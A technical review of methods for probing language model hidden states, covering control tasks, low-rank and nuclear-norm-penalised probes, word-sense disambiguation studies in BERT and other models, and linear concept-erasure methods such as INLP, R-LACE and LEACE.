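The large MLP gains 0.1 points over the linear probe on the real task and more than 21 points on the control task, so its extra capacity goes almost entirely into memorising. Limiting the rank reduces memorisation with little loss of accuracy on the real task, but the rank-10 linear probe still gets 64% of the random labels right. Dropout, which randomly switches off inputs during training, was then the most common way to restrain probes, but it did not reliably make the MLPs more selective. The linear probe also reached 96.3% on an untrained recurrent network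 that ran on ELMo's word embeddings, so its 97.2% on ELMo is weak evidence of what ELMo's upper layers had learned.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises selectivity, arguing that control labels do not behave like language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but a control task gives it the same label everywhere, so the best model for the task is one that only memorises. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) challenges the premise that control accuracy depends only on the probe. Control accuracy dropped substantially when a random network replaced the trained one, so it also depends on how easily the hidden states reveal which word they belong to. A difference in selectivity between two networks or layers is therefore ambiguous, and it is safer to compare several probes on the same hidden states.

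*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who already has the hidden states. Labels that a probe has to memorise take more bits than labels that follow a simple rule. The method does not require tuning the probe for selectivity. Control tasks are still used, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, presents them as the check on probe accuracy.

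A control with random labels measures memorisation only if the test labels follow the same random rule as the training labels. Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *What are They Thinking?*, trained linear probes for ambition, investigation, democracy and envy in seven language models. As a control, they randomised the training labels but tested against the true labels, and accuracy fell to about 50%. Any probe would fall to chance under these conditions, however much it could memorise, because the random labels carry no information about the true ones.

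The rule for assigning random labels also has to fit the concept. In a study of "bank", every example contains that word, so assigning one random label per word would give every example the same label. Random labels for the context words, such as "fished" and "borrowed", would be a better control.

### Parts of speech in a handful of dimensions

Hernandez and Andreas (2021), in *The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry of Contextualized Word Representations*, put an MLP after the projection even though it can memorise. They wanted to find the smallest number of dimensions that hold the information in any form. If a linear classifier failed on three dimensions, either the projection had lost the information or the classifier could not read it. An MLP can read many more arrangements, so its failure is stronger evidence that the projection lost the information. However, the network itself may be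 unable to read a subspace that only an MLP can decode.

They trained a separate projection and MLP for every rank from 1 to 32, and then for 64, 128 and so on up to the full dimension. The rank they report is the smallest whose held-out accuracy came within five percentage points of the best. The tasks were to predict a word's part of speech, the grammatical relation between two linked words (such as subject and verb), and which word another word depends on. Each had a control task. These are some of the results, as accuracy and rank:

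| Hidden states | Part of speech | Control | Relation | Control | Dependency | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo, layer 1 | 93%, 5 | 88%, 256 | 93%, 3 | 40%, 512 | 84%, 13 | 82%, 17 |
| BERT, layer 1 | 84%, 5 | 80%, 128 | 88%, 6 | 43%, 256 | 71%, 17 | 80%, 9 |
| BERT, layer 8 | 88%, 7 | 75%, 256 | 90%, 5 | 25%, 64 | 81%, 13 | 71%, 12 |
| BERT, layer 12 | 85%, 10 | 68%, 256 | 88%, 6 | 20%, 24 | 76%, 20 | 65%, 11 |

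In these layers, the probe needed 128 to 256 dimensions to predict random part-of-speech labels, but at most ten to predict the real ones. This is better evidence than accuracy alone, because the MLP had the same chance to memorise in both tasks. The dependency task is the exception, because in BERT its control needed fewer dimensions than the real task. This is probably because the control had only three possible rules: a word always attaches to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last.

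Hernandez and Andreas also replaced the MLP with a linear classifier at the same rank. They found it slightly worse overall and concluded that the encodings are partly non-linear. In ELMo's first layer, however, the linear classifier was slightly more accurate on parts of speech (94% against 93% for the MLP). It was less accurate on dependencies (80% against 84%) and much less accurate on the part-of-speech control (72% against 88%), which suggests that for parts of speech in this model, the MLP mainly helped with memorising.

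The probes needed only a few dimensions, but these did not correspond to a few neurons. When the researchers removed coordinates of BERT's hidden states one at a time, always choosing the one that mattered least, they had to keep more than half of the 768 to preserve accuracy. A better search might find a smaller set, but this result is what we would expect if the subspace lies at an angle to the coordinate axes.

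Their last experiment removed two small subspaces from BERT's final layer, a three-dimensional one that distinguishes verb forms and a four-dimensional one that distinguishes kinds of nouns. The test sentences had the form "The author that the senators hurt is okay", with either the subject or the main verb blanked out. Removing the noun subspace weakened BERT's preference for "author" over "authors" but hardly affected its choice of verb form. Removing the verb subspace mainly affected the choice of verb form instead. BERT could still tell nouns from verbs, since the total probability it gave to nouns in the subject position fell only from 85% to 82%.

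The effect is convincing because the two subspaces act as controls for each other. But BERT computes its word predictions directly from the final layer, so the experiment shows only that this last step depends on the subspaces, not that earlier layers use them to work out agreement.

### Three ways to keep the rank low

The simplest approach is to train a separate probe for each fixed value of k. k cannot be learned by gradient descent directly, because rank is an integer and has no useful derivative. Training several probes usually takes little extra compute, since the network only has to process the sentences once. The subspaces need not be nested, so the best four-dimensional one may not contain the best three-dimensional one.

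*WAQS* (2026) limits the rank of a quadratic probe, which lies between a linear classifier and an MLP. The quadratic part of the probe's score is hᵀMh, where h is the hidden state and M is a symmetric matrix. In Llama 3 8B, a full M would have almost 17 million entries. The method replaces M with ½(UVᵀ + VUᵀ), where U and V each have a small number of columns, such as 4, 8 or 16. This part of the score then equals the dot product of Uᵀh and Vᵀh. With eight columns each, U and V have only 65,536 parameters in total, but they can span different subspaces, so together they can use up to 16 dimensions of the hidden state.

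A researcher can also start with more columns than necessary and add a penalty that favours low rank. Any matrix W is a sum of rank-1 pieces, each with a weight called a singular value, σ_i, and the rank is the number of weights that are not zero. The Schatten-p norm is

(Σ_i σ_iᵖ)^(1/p).

With p = 2, the Schatten p-norm is the square root of the sum of all squared entries, and with p = 1 it is the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values. *An Overview of Low-Rank Structures in the Training and Adaptation* (2025) explains that the nuclear norm is the tightest convex approximation to the rank. Values of p below 1 approximate the rank more closely but make the penalty non-convex, so training can settle on a poor solution.

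The nuclear norm is easy to penalise in a factorised probe. *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers* (2024) derives the bound

‖W‖_* ≤ ½(‖A‖² + ‖B‖²) for W = ABᵀ,

where ‖W‖_* is the nuclear norm and ‖A‖² is the sum of the squared entries of A. The two sides are equal when each factor takes the square root of every singular value. The cheapest way to write a given W as a product therefore costs exactly its nuclear norm, and an ordinary squared penalty on A and B acts as a penalty on the sum of the singular values.

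A squared penalty on W itself shrinks the singular values but, unlike the nuclear norm, does not set small ones to zero. Suppose the data alone would give singular values of 5, 2 and 0.3. In a least-squares fit with penalty strength 0.5, the nuclear norm subtracts 0.5 from each, stopping at zero, which leaves 4.5, 1.5 and 0. The penalty ½ · 0.5 · ‖W‖² divides each by 1.5, which leaves 3.33, 1.33 and 0.2, so the rank remains three. A classifier's loss is not least squares, but the two penalties differ in the same way.

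The Schatten probe of Appapogu and colleagues penalises matching columns of A and B jointly, so a pair with little effect on the predictions shrinks towards zero. After training, they multiply the factors, use singular value decomposition (SVD) to recover the rank-1 pieces, and keep the leading directions. They still have to choose the penalty strength using held-out data. *Pareto Probing* (2020) uses both rank and the nuclear norm to measure a probe's complexity, and cites earlier work in which a bias towards small nuclear norms made networks generalise worse.

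The third option is to train W without a rank limit and truncate it afterwards, keeping the k components with the largest singular values. Appapogu and colleagues obtain a subspace from an ordinary linear probe this way. Truncation gives the closest rank-k matrix to W, but not necessarily the one whose predictions are closest to W's. For example, suppose W has one component with singular value 3, along a direction where hidden states have a standard deviation of 0.1, and another with singular value 1, along a direction where the standard deviation is 2. The first shifts the scores by about 0.3 and the second by about 2, but truncation to rank one keeps the first and discards the second.

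Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, compared training a low-rank update with truncating a full-rank one on a related task. They trained translators, which map a hidden state from inside GPT-2 small to a vector from which the model's own output step can predict the next word. Each translator is the identity matrix plus an update whose rank they limited. They scored the translators by KL divergence, which measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the model's actual ones. In the final layer, an update trained at rank 64 came within 7% of the full-rank divergence. Truncating a full-rank update to rank 64 raised the divergence by 54%, and projecting the full-rank update onto a random 64-dimensional subspace raised the divergence more than tenfold.

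The truncated update kept only 59% of the sum of squared entries, so the full-rank solution was not close to low rank. The update trained at rank 64 was a different solution that predicted almost as well. Pettyjohn and colleagues explain that the two updates need to agree only on hidden states the model produces, and only in ways that affect its output.

The translators, however, predict words rather than separate classes. A 768 × 768 update can have hundreds of sizeable singular values. A linear probe for ten classes has at most nine nonzero ones once the average of its rows is subtracted, so truncating it to rank nine loses nothing. Training at the target rank k should matter most when k is well below K − 1, where K is the number of classes, as when a researcher looks for the three dimensions that best separate 28 professions.

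### Choosing the rank

A researcher choosing the rank k needs three separate sets of examples, one to train a probe at each k, one to compare the probes, and one to measure the accuracy of the chosen probe. The k with the highest accuracy on the second set tends to be larger than necessary, because accuracy levels off as k grows and noise then determines which k scores highest. At 90% accuracy on 1,000 examples, the standard error is about one percentage point. Researchers therefore usually choose the smallest k whose accuracy is within a stated tolerance of the best.

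The number of dimensions a probe needs depends on how much accuracy loss is tolerated. Hernandez and Andreas accepted a loss of up to five points and found that parts of speech in ELMo's first layer needed five dimensions. At that rank, their linear classifier lost three points, falling from 97% to 94%. Hewitt and Liang's rank-10 probe lost only 0.2 points on the same layer. Both ranks are defensible, so a reported rank means little without the tolerance and the type of classifier.

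Accuracy also depends on how the researcher reduces the dimensions. Abdelwahab and colleagues used PCA to reduce the hidden states of Llama 3 8B before training their probe for ambition. At layer 15, accuracy was 74% with 20 dimensions, 80% with 80 and 91% with all 4,096. The 91% probe is linear and has two classes, so it uses a single direction, and the lower accuracies don't show that ambition takes more than 80 dimensions. More likely, much of this direction lies outside the 80 dimensions along which the hidden states vary most.

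The number of dimensions needed depends most on the concept itself. Grammatical relations took three to six dimensions in ELMo and BERT, while dependencies took 11 to 21. Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, studied hierarchies such as Osaka, Japan, Eastern Asia and Asia. Their scores peaked at roughly 150 to 250 dimensions in four models with 3,000 to 5,000 coordinates per hidden state.

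For each level of a hierarchy, they estimated a linear map from the hidden state of a child, such as "Osaka", to that of its parent, "Japan", at a later layer. They inverted this map, keeping only its k largest singular values, to turn each parent into a direction among the children's hidden states. They classified each child by choosing the parent whose direction had the largest dot product with the child's hidden state, rather than by training a classifier. They also added and subtracted these directions to see whether the model would name a different parent. The scores at each k combine both tests and average over five domains: locations, people, organisations, organisms and research topics.

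The 150 to 250 dimensions therefore describe a relation with many possible parents. Even a linear classifier could use up to 262 dimensions to separate the 263 country-level entries in the location data alone, but it would need at most four to separate five continents. The peak may also be partly due to the method. Inverting a map divides by its singular values, so each additional small singular value adds a direction that amplifies noise, as inverting a poorly estimated covariance matrix does in LDA.

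The best subspace for reading a hierarchy was not always the best for changing the output. Maps trained on one domain still classified many examples from other domains correctly, but adding their directions changed the model's answers much less often, and for some pairs of domains almost never. Choosing a rank for accuracy alone can miss this difference between classifying examples and changing answers.

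### Probe directions vary with the training data

Two probes with the same accuracy can use noticeably different directions. *Beyond Single Concept Vector* (Zhao, Zhao et al., 2024) measured this for 16 concepts, including "bird" and "town", in Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Gemma 7B. For each concept, GPT-4o wrote 5,000 positive and 5,000 negative examples. The study then trained 1,000 logistic regressions per concept, each on 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative examples drawn with replacement. The cosine similarity between the resulting directions ranged from about 0.8 to 0.9, which corresponds to angles of 26 to 37 degrees.

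The probes differ partly because many directions separate 2,000 examples about equally well when hidden states have thousands of coordinates. If every probe direction were the true direction plus independent noise, a cosine of 0.85 between two probes would imply a cosine of 0.92 between each probe and the true direction, and averaging ten probes would raise this to 0.99. The real samples fit this assumption less well. All 1,000 samples came from the same pool, and any two shared about 18% of their examples, so probes trained on separately collected data could differ more. Averaging also cannot remove a bias that all the examples share, such as a pattern in how GPT-4o writes about birds.

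Zhao and colleagues fitted a Gaussian distribution to the 1,000 directions and proposed it as the concept's subspace. Directions drawn from near its centre classified as well as the trained probes, and sometimes better. But the distribution's spread reflects uncertainty in the estimate and would shrink with more training data even if the network stayed the same, so it is not evidence that the concept occupies several dimensions.

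For projections of higher rank, comparing individual basis vectors is misleading because training fixes only their span. A better measure is ‖U₁ᵀU₂‖²/k, where U₁ and U₂ are orthonormal bases from two training samples and the norm is again the root of the sum of squared entries. It is 1 for identical subspaces, 0 for perpendicular ones and k/d on average for random ones. With one dimension it is the squared cosine, so a cosine of 0.85 gives an overlap of 0.72, compared with 0.0002 expected by chance in 4,096 dimensions. The two directions are then much closer than expected by chance, but removing one would still leave part of the other.

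## Separating the senses of one word

Ambiguous words are a good test of a low-rank projection because the same spelling can have different meanings, so a probe cannot succeed by memorising one label for each word.

### One matrix for every word

In *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT* (2019), Coenen, Reif and colleagues began by measuring how well BERT separates word senses without a projection. They used SemCor, a corpus in which annotators had labeled words with their senses from WordNet, a database of English word meanings. For each sense, they averaged the final-layer hidden states of its occurrences. They then gave each word in a separate test set the sense with the nearest average, or the most common sense if the word was missing from SemCor. This method's F1 score, which here is close to plain accuracy, was 71.1%, compared with 64.8% for always choosing the most common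 sense.

Next they trained a linear map to bring occurrences of the same sense closer together and push different senses apart. Let B have 768 rows and k columns, so that z = Bᵀh turns a hidden state into k numbers. The loss is roughly

(average cos(z_i, z_j) over pairs with different senses) − (average cos(z_i, z_j) over pairs with the same sense),

where cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. Researchers call a loss of this kind contrastive. It compares pairs and has no output for individual senses, so one matrix can serve thousands of words.

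Training on this loss alone mostly pushed apart clusters that were already well separated, which lowers the loss but does not change which sense's average is nearest. Coenen and colleagues therefore clamped the cosines to within 0.1 of their averages before training, with one average for same-sense pairs and another for different-sense pairs. If the clamp applies to each pair, and different-sense pairs start with an average cosine of 0.5, then moving a pair from 0.45 to 0.40 lowers the loss, but moving it from 0.40 to 0.20 does not. A different-sense pair above 0.6 also has no gradient, so the most confusing pairs do not affect training until changes made for other pairs bring them to 0.6 or below.

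The cosines depend on BBᵀ, since z_iᵀz_j = h_iᵀBBᵀh_j. BBᵀ selects a k-dimensional subspace and stretches some directions within it more than others, so B is not itself a projection. The projection UUᵀ onto the same subspace would lose the stretching, so it might classify less accurately.

As a control, the researchers compared each trained matrix with a random one of the same size. These are the accuracies in per cent:

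| Dimensions | Trained matrix | Random matrix |
|---|---|---|
| 768 | 71.3 | 70.7 |
| 512 | 71.5 | 70.5 |
| 256 | 71.3 | 69.9 |
| 128 | 71.2 | 69.6 |
| 64 | 70.2 | 68.0 |
| 32 | 68.0 | 64.6 |
| 16 | 65.3 | 61.0 |

With 128 dimensions, the trained matrix did as well as the full hidden state. On its own, this is weak evidence that word senses occupy a 128-dimensional subspace, because a random matrix of the same size lost less than two points. A random projection to k dimensions preserves the angles between vectors with an error of about 1/√k, which at k = 128 is often small enough to find the nearest average. The results at lower ranks are more informative. With 32 dimensions, the trained matrix kept about half of the full hidden state's 6.3-point advantage over always choosing the most common sense, while the random matrix kept none of it.

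These ranks do not show how many dimensions it takes to separate the senses of a single word. The means of two senses of one word differ along a single direction, but that direction can vary from word to word, and the training data covered 8,542 senses.

Coenen and colleagues also suggest that sense and syntax occupy perpendicular subspaces. They multiplied their matrix by one that Hewitt and Manning designed to recover distances in a sentence's parse tree, and the singular values of the product fell to zero faster than those of either matrix. However, this would also happen if the two matrices were identical, because the product's singular values would be the squares of the originals. Comparing orthonormal bases for the two subspaces would be a better test.

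### Classifiers for single words

The alternative is to train a separate classifier for each word, as Hadiwinoto, Ng and Gan (2019) did in *Improved Word Sense Disambiguation Using Pre-Trained Contextualized Word Representations*. For a word w, the predicted probabilities are softmax(W_w h + b_w), where W_w has one row for each of the word's senses. The probe direction that separates two senses is the difference between their rows. SemCor has 22,436 combinations of word and part of speech but only about 226,000 labelled examples, roughly ten per combination. Separate classifiers need 768 weights for each of SemCor's 33,362 senses, or 25.6 million in total, while a shared matrix of rank 128 has 98,304.

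Despite having so few examples per word, the classifiers averaged 72.7% over four test sets, against 71.0% for nearest-neighbour matching on the same BERT hidden states. Adding the surrounding sentences raised the scores to 73.7% and 72.3% respectively, so for nearest-neighbour matching, the extra context helped almost as much as training a classifier.

Nearest-neighbour matching has several versions. Hadiwinoto and colleagues copied the sense of the closest training example. *BERT Has Uncommon Sense* (2021) describes a 2019 system by Wiedemann and colleagues that took a vote among the k closest examples and set new records on two benchmarks. In *LMMS Reloaded* (2021), Loureiro, Jorge and Camacho-Collados averaged the example vectors for each sense, as Coenen and colleagues had done. SemCor covers only 16% of WordNet's senses, so they estimated many of the missing vectors by averaging those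 of related senses.

For two senses, choosing the nearer average is much like classifying along the difference in means. LDA also needs a covariance matrix, and ten examples per word are far too few to estimate one. A matrix shared by all words avoids this problem by pooling their examples, much as LDA pools the within-class scatter of all classes.

A shared matrix should also help with words outside its training data, provided that contexts affect different words in similar ways. The published scores do not test this, because words missing from SemCor received their most common sense whatever the matrix was. Any difference between the trained and random matrices therefore comes from words that were in SemCor. A researcher could test the idea directly by training the matrix on half of the vocabulary and measuring nearest-average accuracy on the other half. Each new word would still need at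 least one labelled example per sense, because the matrix gives only the distances between occurrences, not the names of senses.

### The depth at which senses separate

*Transformer visualization via dictionary learning* (Yun, Chen and colleagues, 2021) follows the word "left" through BERT's 12 layers. Dictionary learning approximates each hidden state as a non-negative weighted sum of a few vectors from a learned list, without using labels. At the input, the occurrences of "left" with the most weight on one of these vectors included both "left his family" and "left hand". At layer 2, most of the highest-weighted occurrences meant departing, and at layer 4 all of them did. A logistic regression using only this vector's weight at layer 4 distinguished the verb from other uses of "left" with an F1 of 96.5%.

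The labels in this test were parts of speech, so a vector for verbs in general would perform as well as one for the meaning "depart". Even the verb "leave" has several senses, since a person can leave a room or leave money to a nephew.

WordNet's finer distinctions tend to appear later. Loureiro and colleagues computed sense averages separately at every layer of 14 models (BERT and three related families) and tested them on hidden states from the same layer. These are the F1 scores for four models with 24 layers:

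| Model | Input | Layer 1 | Layer 8 | Best layer | Layer 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-L | 53 | 58 | 69 | 75 (layer 23) | 72 |
| RoBERTa-L | 53 | 57 | 73 | 75 (layer 15) | 71 |
| XLNet-L | 51 | 57 | 73 | 73 (layer 8) | 68 |
| ALBERT-XL | 54 | 65 | 71 | 71 (layer 12) | 64 |

The input scores measure how often this method succeeds before attention adds any context. The last layer was not the best in any of the 14 models, and the second-to-last layer was the best in five of the six versions of BERT. A common explanation is that the last layers specialise in predicting words.

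Which layer scores highest often means little. In XLNet-L, every layer from 6 to 23 scored between 71 and 73. On standard test sets, this model's layer 8 alone scored 57.5%, while its second-to-last layer scored 70.4%. These test sets included senses missing from SemCor, and their estimated vectors may explain part of the reversal. A weighted sum of all layers, with weights based on the earlier scores, reached 73.8%.

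The profile also depends on the method for reading the hidden states. Coenen and colleagues' matrix improved accuracy much more in BERT's earlier layers than in its last one, so the earlier layers contained information about word sense that plain cosine similarity missed. Nearest-average accuracy could therefore rise from one layer to the next because other differences between hidden states have shrunk, even if the later layer adds no information about the sense.

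### Attention to the disambiguating word

Attention can move a word's hidden state toward the wrong sense as well as the right one. Coenen and colleagues took 25,096 pairs of SemCor sentences that used one word in two senses, such as "went to London" and "went prone on his stomach", and joined each pair with "and". The word's hidden state was closer to the average for the wrong sense than to the average for the right one in 2.4% of cases when the sentences were separate and 8.2% when they were joined. Their trained matrix reduced these rates only slightly, to 2.3% and 7.3%, even though it had been trained on the same corpus.

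In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) looked for the attention heads responsible for disambiguation. A head is one of several parallel units in an attention layer, each with its own weights for choosing which tokens to attend to. They studied Pythia, a family of GPT-style models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, using sentence pairs such as "She liked the marinated lamb" and "She liked the friendly lamb". People had rated how related the two uses of each word were. For every layer, Rivière and Trott calculated how much of the variation in these ratings they could predict from the cosine distance between the word's hidden states in the two sentences.

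In each model's best layer, this share (R²) was 0.15 for the 14-million-parameter model, 0.52 for the 410-million one and 0.60 for the 6.9-billion one, compared with 0.64 for human agreement. The best layer was the third of six in the smallest model but the last of 24 in the 410-million one, so the last layer is not always a poor place to look for word senses.

In the smallest model, one head in layer 3 gave the adjective an average of 76% of its attention when it processed the noun. During training, this attention rose at about the same time as R². But the adjective always came directly before the noun, so the head might simply attend to the previous token. Rivière and Trott ran three tests of this possibility:

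- They compared each head's attention to the adjective with its attention to the previous token in general. Two heads in layer 3 attended more to the adjective, at least during part of training.
- They inserted words, as in "friendly sort of lamb". The head with 76% attention now attended mainly to the word just before the noun, while the other layer-3 head still attended to the adjective.
- They used verbs and nouns as cues, as in "He swung the bat". In the smallest model, largely different heads attended to these.

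In the 410-million model, a few heads attended to the cue in all three tests.

To test whether the heads mattered, the researchers set the heads' query and key weights to zero, so that attention no longer depended on the tokens' content. In the smallest model, this lowered R² in layer 3 by 0.03 more than the same change to other heads in that layer, a large effect for a model whose R² never rose far above 0.15. In the 410-million-parameter model, disabling the six most consistent heads lowered the average R² across layers by only 0.001 more than disabling control heads, and there was no difference in the best layer. Other heads probably perform some of the same functions, so a clear attention pattern was a poor guide to a head's importance.

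The location also varied between copies of the same model. Rivière and Trott examined nine copies of the smallest model, each with different random starting weights. All improved at similar points in training, but the head that attended most to the cue was in layer 3 in about half of them and in layer 4 in the others.

### Shared spelling as a confound

Spelling cannot help a probe to separate two senses of "bank", but it can mislead a researcher who compares different words. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, measured its effect with a design that varies the word and the sense independently. For example:

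| | Same sense | Different sense |
|---|---|---|
| Same word | "bank" (money) and "bank" (money) | "bank" (money) and "bank" (river) |
| Different word | "bank" (money) and "lender" | "bank" (money) and "guitar" |

One study took 407 ambiguous words from SemCor and compared activations inside the feed-forward parts of nine models, from BERT to LLaMA-2-70B. Activations were most similar for pairs that shared both word and sense, and least similar for pairs that shared neither. The same word in different senses always produced more similar activations than synonyms did. In LLaMA-2-70B, the average cosine similarity was 0.117 for one word in two senses and 0.076 for synonyms.

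To compare models, Ait Hou and Hwa divided this gap by the full range:

R_lex = (one word in two senses − synonyms) / (same word and sense − different word and sense).

A positive R_lex means spelling contributes more to similarity than meaning does. R_lex fell from 0.74 to 0.29 over GPT-2's layers but stayed positive in every layer of every model tested.

They argue that the models do not merely inherit this overlap from the token embeddings, and they propose that an R_lex higher than the embeddings' own would show this. But the embeddings scored 0.71 to 0.88, well above both the average of 0.45 in LLaMA-2-70B and the values in GPT-2's later layers. By this criterion, the overlap could come largely from the embeddings and weaken with depth. Whatever its source, the overlap confounds comparisons of senses.

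A projection can remove spelling from the activations, at least for the words used to fit it. For each of 62 words, the researchers subtracted the average activation of its synonyms from the word's own average, then applied PCA to the differences. Removing the first 20 directions narrowed the gap between pairs of the same word in different senses and pairs of synonyms by 37 to 51%, and removing 50 reversed it. Fifty directions can cover most of the variation among 62 difference vectors, so a test on new words would better show whether this subspace represents spelling in general.

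Because of this confound, the choice of pairs matters for a contrastive loss. If the different-sense pairs include "bank" and "guitar", a matrix can lower the loss by separating words instead of senses. If both members of every pair are the same word, the matrix can't use spelling to distinguish same-sense pairs from different-sense pairs, and reducing what all occurrences of the word share makes differences in sense stand out. Coenen and colleagues trained only on words with at least two senses and at least two occurrences of each, which suggests that they paired occurrences of the same word.

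A direction that separates two uses of "bank" may not represent finance in general. To support the claim that it does, a researcher would have to show that the direction places "lender" on the same side as the financial "bank".

### Reading senses from individual coordinates

The methods so far combine many coordinates of the hidden state with learned weights. Nalagatla, in *Bag of Dims*, argues that this training is mostly unnecessary because individual coordinates already represent meanings through their signs. The method starts by running every token in the vocabulary through the model alone. For a category such as animals, it takes 50 example tokens and gives each coordinate the score

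AUC = (1 + |p₁ − p₀|) / 2,

where p₁ is the share of the examples for which the coordinate is positive and p₀ is the same share for the vocabulary as a whole. A coordinate that is positive for 90% of animals and 40% of other tokens scores 0.75, the usual minimum for inclusion. To classify a new token, the method counts how many of the selected coordinates have the expected sign.

Across 175 categories, counting signs achieved an average AUC of 0.981, and a trained logistic regression achieved 0.9997. AUC is the probability that a random member of the category scores higher than a random non-member. In a vocabulary of 248,000 tokens, the size of Qwen 3.5-4B's, about 4,600 unrelated tokens would score higher than a typical animal token at an AUC of 0.981, compared with only about 75 at 0.9997. With only 50 positive examples, the comparison is informative only for tokens that the probe has not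 seen.

More importantly, these categories are not word senses. Nalagatla tested senses on 77 words that have one meaning inside a category and another outside it, such as "bat" the animal and "bat" the sports equipment. The category's sign pattern scored the word higher in the sentence that used the meaning inside the category in 77 to 79% of cases in three models and in 60% in Qwen3-32B. Guessing would give 50%, and with 77 cases the standard error is about five points. Nalagatla limits the claim to such shifts between categories, not finer distinctions between senses. The test included no trained probe, so the gain of 0.018 does not show how much training would help with word senses.

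The sign patterns are also more like a learned direction than their name suggests, because counting agreements is the same as replacing every coordinate with +1 or −1 and taking a dot product with a fixed vector of signs. The best single coordinate had an average AUC of only 0.77 to 0.84, depending on the model, so the high scores come from combining many coordinates. Similarly, reversing a category's signs near the end of the network made the model much less likely to produce that category's words only when the change covered more than about 200 to 500 coordinates.

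Counting signs works well if the coordinates are nearly independent, because a trained probe then has little shared noise to cancel. Nalagatla found that the signs of two coordinates share less than 0.006 bits of information on average, but even very weak correlations can add up. The average in Qwen 3.5-4B is 0.0014 bits, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.04. If 900 coordinates all had this correlation in the direction of the pattern, the variance of their sum would be about 40 times as large as if they were independent.

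The evidence that training helps is modest but more direct for actual word senses. Hadiwinoto and colleagues' classifiers scored 1.4 to 1.7 points higher than matching with untransformed hidden states. Coenen and colleagues' matrix added at most 0.4 points in BERT's last layer, but more in earlier layers.

Selecting coordinates individually can miss information about a word's sense, as Ait Hou and Hwa's results for GPT-2 show. For 20 ambiguous words, a classifier trained on the quarter of feed-forward neurons that best distinguished the senses was 89.8% accurate, compared with 88.3% for one trained on all the neurons. A classifier trained on neurons that barely distinguished the senses individually still reached 83.6%. Part of this accuracy may come from predicting the most frequent sense, but the rest would have to come from combining many weak signals, which a method that keeps only clearly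 informative coordinates would discard.

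## Checking that a projection holds the whole concept and little else

A probe's accuracy on a subspace shows only that the concept can be read there. In Ait Hou and Hwa's experiment, for instance, discarding the most informative neurons would have been a poor way to remove a word's sense. Before claiming that a subspace holds a concept, a researcher has to remove the subspace and check what remains.

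### What the best direction leaves behind

In the two-dimensional example, the mean difference was Δ = (2, 1), the within-class variances were 9 and 1, and LDA chose the direction (2, 9), which classifies 73% correctly. Removing that direction with an orthogonal projection leaves only the perpendicular direction, (9, −2). Along it, the class means differ by 9·2 − 2·1 = 16 and the variance is 81·9 + 4·1 = 733, so the standard deviation is 27.07. Classification accuracy along this direction is therefore Φ(16/54.15) = Φ(0.295), or about 62%.

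LDA finds the direction that best separates the classes, but other directions can still separate them. Removing the mean difference (2, 1) instead of the LDA direction leaves the direction (1, −2), along which the means differ by 2 − 2 = 0, so accuracy falls to 50%. But a projection onto (2, 1) classifies only 66% correctly. An orthogonal projection reads and removes a concept along the same direction, and in this example the best direction for reading the concept is different from the one that must be removed.

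### Iterative nullspace projection

In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) repeated the projection to remove the leftover information. Their method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), trains a linear classifier to predict the concept, then projects the hidden states onto the classifier's nullspace, the set of vectors to which it gives a score of zero. It trains a new classifier on the projected states, projects again, and stops when no classifier does better than guessing the most frequent class. Each new direction is perpendicular to the earlier ones, so the combined map is still an orthogonal projection. For a two-valued concept, each round removes one dimension.

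Ravfogel and colleagues tested INLP on GloVe vectors for the most male-biased and female-biased words. A linear classifier separated the two groups perfectly at first, but its accuracy fell to 54.4% after ten rounds of INLP and 49.3% after 35. Removing ten directions chosen by hand, such as "woman" minus "man", lowered accuracy only to 80.7%. They concluded that gender spans dozens to hundreds of directions.

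However, the number of rounds is a poor measure of a concept's rank. Here the labels came from each word's position along one direction, "he" minus "she". In the two-dimensional example, INLP with an LDA classifier would remove (2, 9), find the remaining 62%, and then remove (9, −2), leaving nothing, although removing (2, 1) alone would have been enough. *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* proves the same point for linear regression. INLP first removes the direction of the best regressor, (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy, where the rows of X are the hidden states and y holds the labels, but the direction that must be removed is Xᵀy, the covariance between the hidden states and the labels.

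In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) repeated the GloVe experiments with a single projection that removes the difference in means. This projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and changed the nearest neighbours of randomly chosen words less. INLP scored better on a test of stereotyped associations, but most of its effects appeared after linear classifiers could no longer detect gender, so they may come from the extra dimensions it deletes.

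### An adversarial game of fixed rank

R-LACE, the method that *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* introduces, looks for all the directions at once. It sets a linear classifier with weights θ against a projection P:

min over θ, max over P, of Σ_n ℓ(y_n, θᵀPh_n),

where ℓ is the classifier's loss and P can be any orthogonal projection that removes exactly k dimensions. The classifier tries to lower the loss and the projection tries to raise it. Because the projection can remove only k dimensions, it has to spend them on what the classifier needs most.

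The average of two projections is usually not a projection, so the set of allowed P isn't convex and gradient methods can get stuck. R-LACE therefore enlarges the set to its convex hull, called the Fantope, which contains all symmetric matrices whose eigenvalues lie between 0 and 1 and sum to a fixed number. It then alternates between a gradient step for the classifier and a gradient step for P, after which it moves P back into the Fantope. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (2022) uses the same relaxation with k = 1.

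For linear regression, the exact solution to the game is to remove the direction Xᵀy. The predictor then does no better than if it ignored the hidden states. *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* found no such formula for logistic regression, but a theorem published a year later gives one for two classes.

### LEACE

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) prove in *LEACE* that no linear predictor can beat a constant guess, under any convex loss, if and only if every class has the same mean hidden state. They call this condition linear guardedness.

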